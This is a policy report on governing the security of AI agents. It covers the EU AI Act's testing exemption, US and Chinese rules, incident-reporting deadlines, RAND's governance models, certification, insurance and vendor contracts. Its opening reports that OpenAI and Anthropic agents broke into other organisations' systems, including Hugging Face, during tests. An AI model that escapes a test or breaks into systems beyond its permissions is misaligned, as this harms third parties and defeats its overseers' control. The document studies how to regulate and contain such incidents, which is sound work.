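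The European Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission found those insufficient. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies by early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

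The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which says the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service (quoted in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*). Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), thinks it is a stretch to say that an agent was put into service by escaping from a test.

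An unnamed Commission official gives a different answer in the same article, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission also told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties of advanced developers last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. It has said that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident that also happened in testing. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company uses only internally.

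The exemption looks strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release. It is much weaker for a model already on sale, because Article 2(8) covers only testing before release. It is also weaker if a company uses an unreleased model for daily work, since that may count as putting it into service. The official's reading would be good policy, but the Act doesn't clearly say that an accident can end the exemption, so a court may have to decide.

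If the exemption holds, the tests most likely to cause a break-in will have the least legal oversight. Küsters points out that aviation's independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. He wants the Commission to set out how developers should report incidents in testing, which it could do without deciding whether the rest of the Act applies.

Other laws may apply whatever happens to the exemption. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

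### American rules

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, is voluntary. Its three priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity (Collins, 2026, *New NIST Initiative Aims to Promote Secure, Interoperable Agentic AI Systems*). The initiative also planned listening sessions with companies in finance, health care and education. Pillsbury thinks it may affect how regulators supervise banks, so a bank could have to explain why it did not follow voluntary standards.

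Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to report critical safety incidents. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer with a weak plan can comply by describing the plan accurately and following it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a shorter reporting deadline.

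Defence procurement is stricter. A standard clause in US defence contracts requires companies that handle sensitive defence information to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. For years, most contractors could assess themselves, but a certification programme called CMMC is phasing in outside assessments, with a second phase scheduled to start in November 2026. Congress has also told the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as tampering and theft, and to include them in contracts.

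No federal law yet sets security requirements for frontier AI in general. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
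| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would matter most for agents. A company like Hugging Face could seek compensation from the developer without first proving which security control had failed. But even if the draft passed quickly, most of its measures would not start for another 18 months.

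### China's numerical tests

A Chinese national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but meeting it has in effect become a condition for entering the market. Companies that offer such services to the public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who use the standard to judge them.

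The standard sets pass marks, which Article 15 does not. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, which prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

These numbers are easy to check, but "security" here includes political and social content as well as attacks on computers. The tests also grade what a model writes, so they give little assurance about how an agent uses its tools. An agent could give 1,000 acceptable answers and still pay a fraudster. China's 2023 rules for generative AI also exclude companies that use it internally without offering it to the public, so they would not cover the invoice agent.

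### Deadlines for reporting an incident

| Rule | What the company reports | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited flaw or severe incident in a product | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
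| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| US defence contracts | A cyber incident affecting defence information | 72 hours |

One break-in could trigger several of these deadlines, each with its own form and recipient. A developer should write its first report to meet the shortest deadline and reuse it for the rest.

All these deadlines depend on the company knowing or suspecting that an incident has happened. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest test incident, so a 24-hour rule would have made little difference without better logs and alerts.

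None of the rules in the table covers a fraudulent payment by the invoice agent. If the firm wants to hear about a flaw in its vendor's harness, it needs to write a disclosure deadline into the contract.

### RAND's four models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how the United States enforces security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and card payments. It also draws on interviews with 17 experts, and describes four ways to secure frontier AI.

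| Model | Who has to comply | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the US government | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | None |

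Under the first model, a new government institute would inspect developers, run its own simulated attacks and suspend operations if necessary. The second would extend FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use. In the third, an industry body would set the rules and could publicly revoke a developer's certificate. The fourth has no compulsory standard, but the government would share intelligence about attackers and might help developers vet staff.

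The electricity industry moved from a voluntary standard to a compulsory one. After a blackout in 1965 cut off power to more than 30 million people, power companies set up a body to write voluntary rules. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and the body asked for legal powers. Congress granted those powers in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Power companies share a network, so one careless company can cut off the others' customers. AI laboratories are less connected, but a stolen model could harm people who never dealt with the company that lost it.

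A law also needs enough people to enforce it. The US health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the office enforcing them had 60 investigators, or one for about 17,000 organisations. FedRAMP had such long delays that some agencies used cloud services it hadn't approved. The EU's 36 evaluators have far fewer companies to supervise, but their work is harder.

The ratings in the table are informed judgements. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which approach produces the best security, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI laboratories. Still, government-enforced standards seem right for a laboratory whose weights need SL4, because the public bears most of the harm from a theft and a voluntary scheme can't make a reluctant competitor take part. They would be excessive for the invoice firm, which bears most of its own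 losses and is better suited to contracts, insurance and certification.

### Certifying and insuring an agent

AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's certification scheme for AI agents. The company is a start-up that also arranges insurance for them. The scheme covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. An auditor checks the vendor's policies and controls. Testers attack the agent with jailbreaks and prompt injections, and check whether it leaks data, invents answers or makes unsafe tool calls. A certificate lasts a year, but the technical tests must be repeated at least every three months. The company revises the standard every quarter.

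Quarterly tests are far better than an annual questionnaire, though an agent may change many times between tests. A certificate also covers the product only as the vendor tested it. If the invoice firm lets a certified agent pay any amount to any account, the certificate won't reveal the mistake. The firm should ask the vendor for the attack success rate, the number of attempts and the permissions the agent had in the test.

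A company that writes a standard and also arranges insurance has mixed incentives. It wants many certified customers, which favors weak tests, but weak tests could lead to claims that make its insurance unprofitable. The risk of claims discourages weak tests only if the company or its insurers pay a significant share of the losses.

Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A company whose policy has such an exclusion may need separate cover, and the insurer offering that cover can ask for security controls before selling it.

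Payment limits make this kind of cover much cheaper to provide. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a fraudster takes everything the agent can pay in a day. With no daily cap, the loss would be nearly 2.5 million euros, so the insurer would expect to pay about 25,000 euros a year. With the firm's cap of 20,000 euros, it would expect to pay 200 euros a year. The 1% is invented, but the ratio between the two payouts would be the same for any other probability.

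Buyers can't learn much about most agents from public documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and only seven agents had any public information about testing by third parties. The index's "safety" category is broader than security, so the number with published security tests may be even lower. Some developers probably run tests and keep the results private. A baseline could fix this cheaply by requiring vendors to publish the date of the last attack test, who ran it, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

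### Paperwork, outdated rules and expense

Critics of compulsory standards say that companies end up completing forms instead of improving security. Mitch and colleagues heard this from security experts, and they cite a study of card-payment security in which some approved scanning tools did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The best reply is to test systems directly. A test can show whether a forged payment request gets through, however good the firm's documents are. But some duties, such as training staff, are hard to check without paperwork, and technical tests can also be poor, as some of the scanners were.

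Rules also go out of date. The US government didn't update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant. The law behind the programme then expired in 2023, which ended enforcement. AI changes much faster than chemical plants. To keep up, a law can state the goal and leave the details to a standard with a fixed review date, although this can cause delays if the law is ready before the standard, as happened in the EU. Another solution, used in the card-payment rules, is to let a company use a different control if it can prove that the control achieves the same objective.

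The expense is a serious problem for small firms. Suppose the invoice agent saves five minutes on each of 30 invoices a day. Over 250 working days, that is 625 hours, worth about 28,000 euros at 45 euros an hour. With quarterly releases, the firm would need 20 days of human testing a year. If testers cost 1,000 euros a day, that would come to 20,000 euros, or about 70% of the savings. A vendor with 100 similar customers could test the shared product once, at a cost of 200 euros per customer. Each customer would then need to check only its own permissions and limits, which takes about a day.

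Open-weight developers often have no customers to share the expense with. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models or code with their papers may be liable under the AI Act. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems and relaxes some duties for open models, but not those in Article 55. A fair minimum for a small publisher would be to sign the files, describe the tests it has run and provide a contact for reporting flaws. It can't monitor thousands of copies on other people's computers, so a standard shouldn't require it to.

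### Who is responsible for what

According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST's draft on AI data centres treats security as a shared responsibility of data-centre operators, their tenants and model owners, but its measures mostly concern the operators. When responsibility is shared, each company can easily expect another to act. A standard should instead assign each duty to the party that can carry it out and prove that it has.

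| Party | What it controls | What it should prove |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training, published files, model updates | Signed files, attack test results, notice of changes |
| Host | Servers, networks, separation of customers | Patching, access records, clearing of memory |
| Harness vendor | Tool calls, storage of keys, logs | Refusal of forbidden calls, prompt warning of flaws |
| Deployer | Permissions, payment limits, human approval | Tested limits, reviewed permissions, attentive approvers |

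One company may have several of these roles. The invoice firm hosts its own model and deploys the agent, so it can't pass either set of duties to anyone else. A company that rents a hosted model has fewer duties but depends more on its contract with the host.

Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it can take on the developer's duties. For general-purpose models, the Commission suggests in its guidelines that someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on the invoice firm's records would use far less.

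If the firm buys its harness from a vendor, the contract could divide responsibility in the same way:

1. The vendor shall tell the firm within 24 hours of learning that someone has exploited a flaw in the harness.
2. The vendor shall give the firm the full results of an independent attack test every three months, including the failures.
3. The vendor shall pay for losses that occur because the harness failed to enforce a limit the firm had set.
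4. The firm shall bear losses from payments that were within its limits or that its staff approved.

The third line gives the vendor a financial reason to make the limits work, and the fourth gives the firm a reason to set them low. A vendor will probably want to cap its liability. That cap should at least cover the most the agent could lose before someone at the firm notices, which is 20,000 euros if the payment server's daily limit holds and staff check every day. If the harness fails and no other limit works, the loss could be over 100 times as large, so the firm should keep enforcing its limits on the payment server even when the vendor promises to pay.
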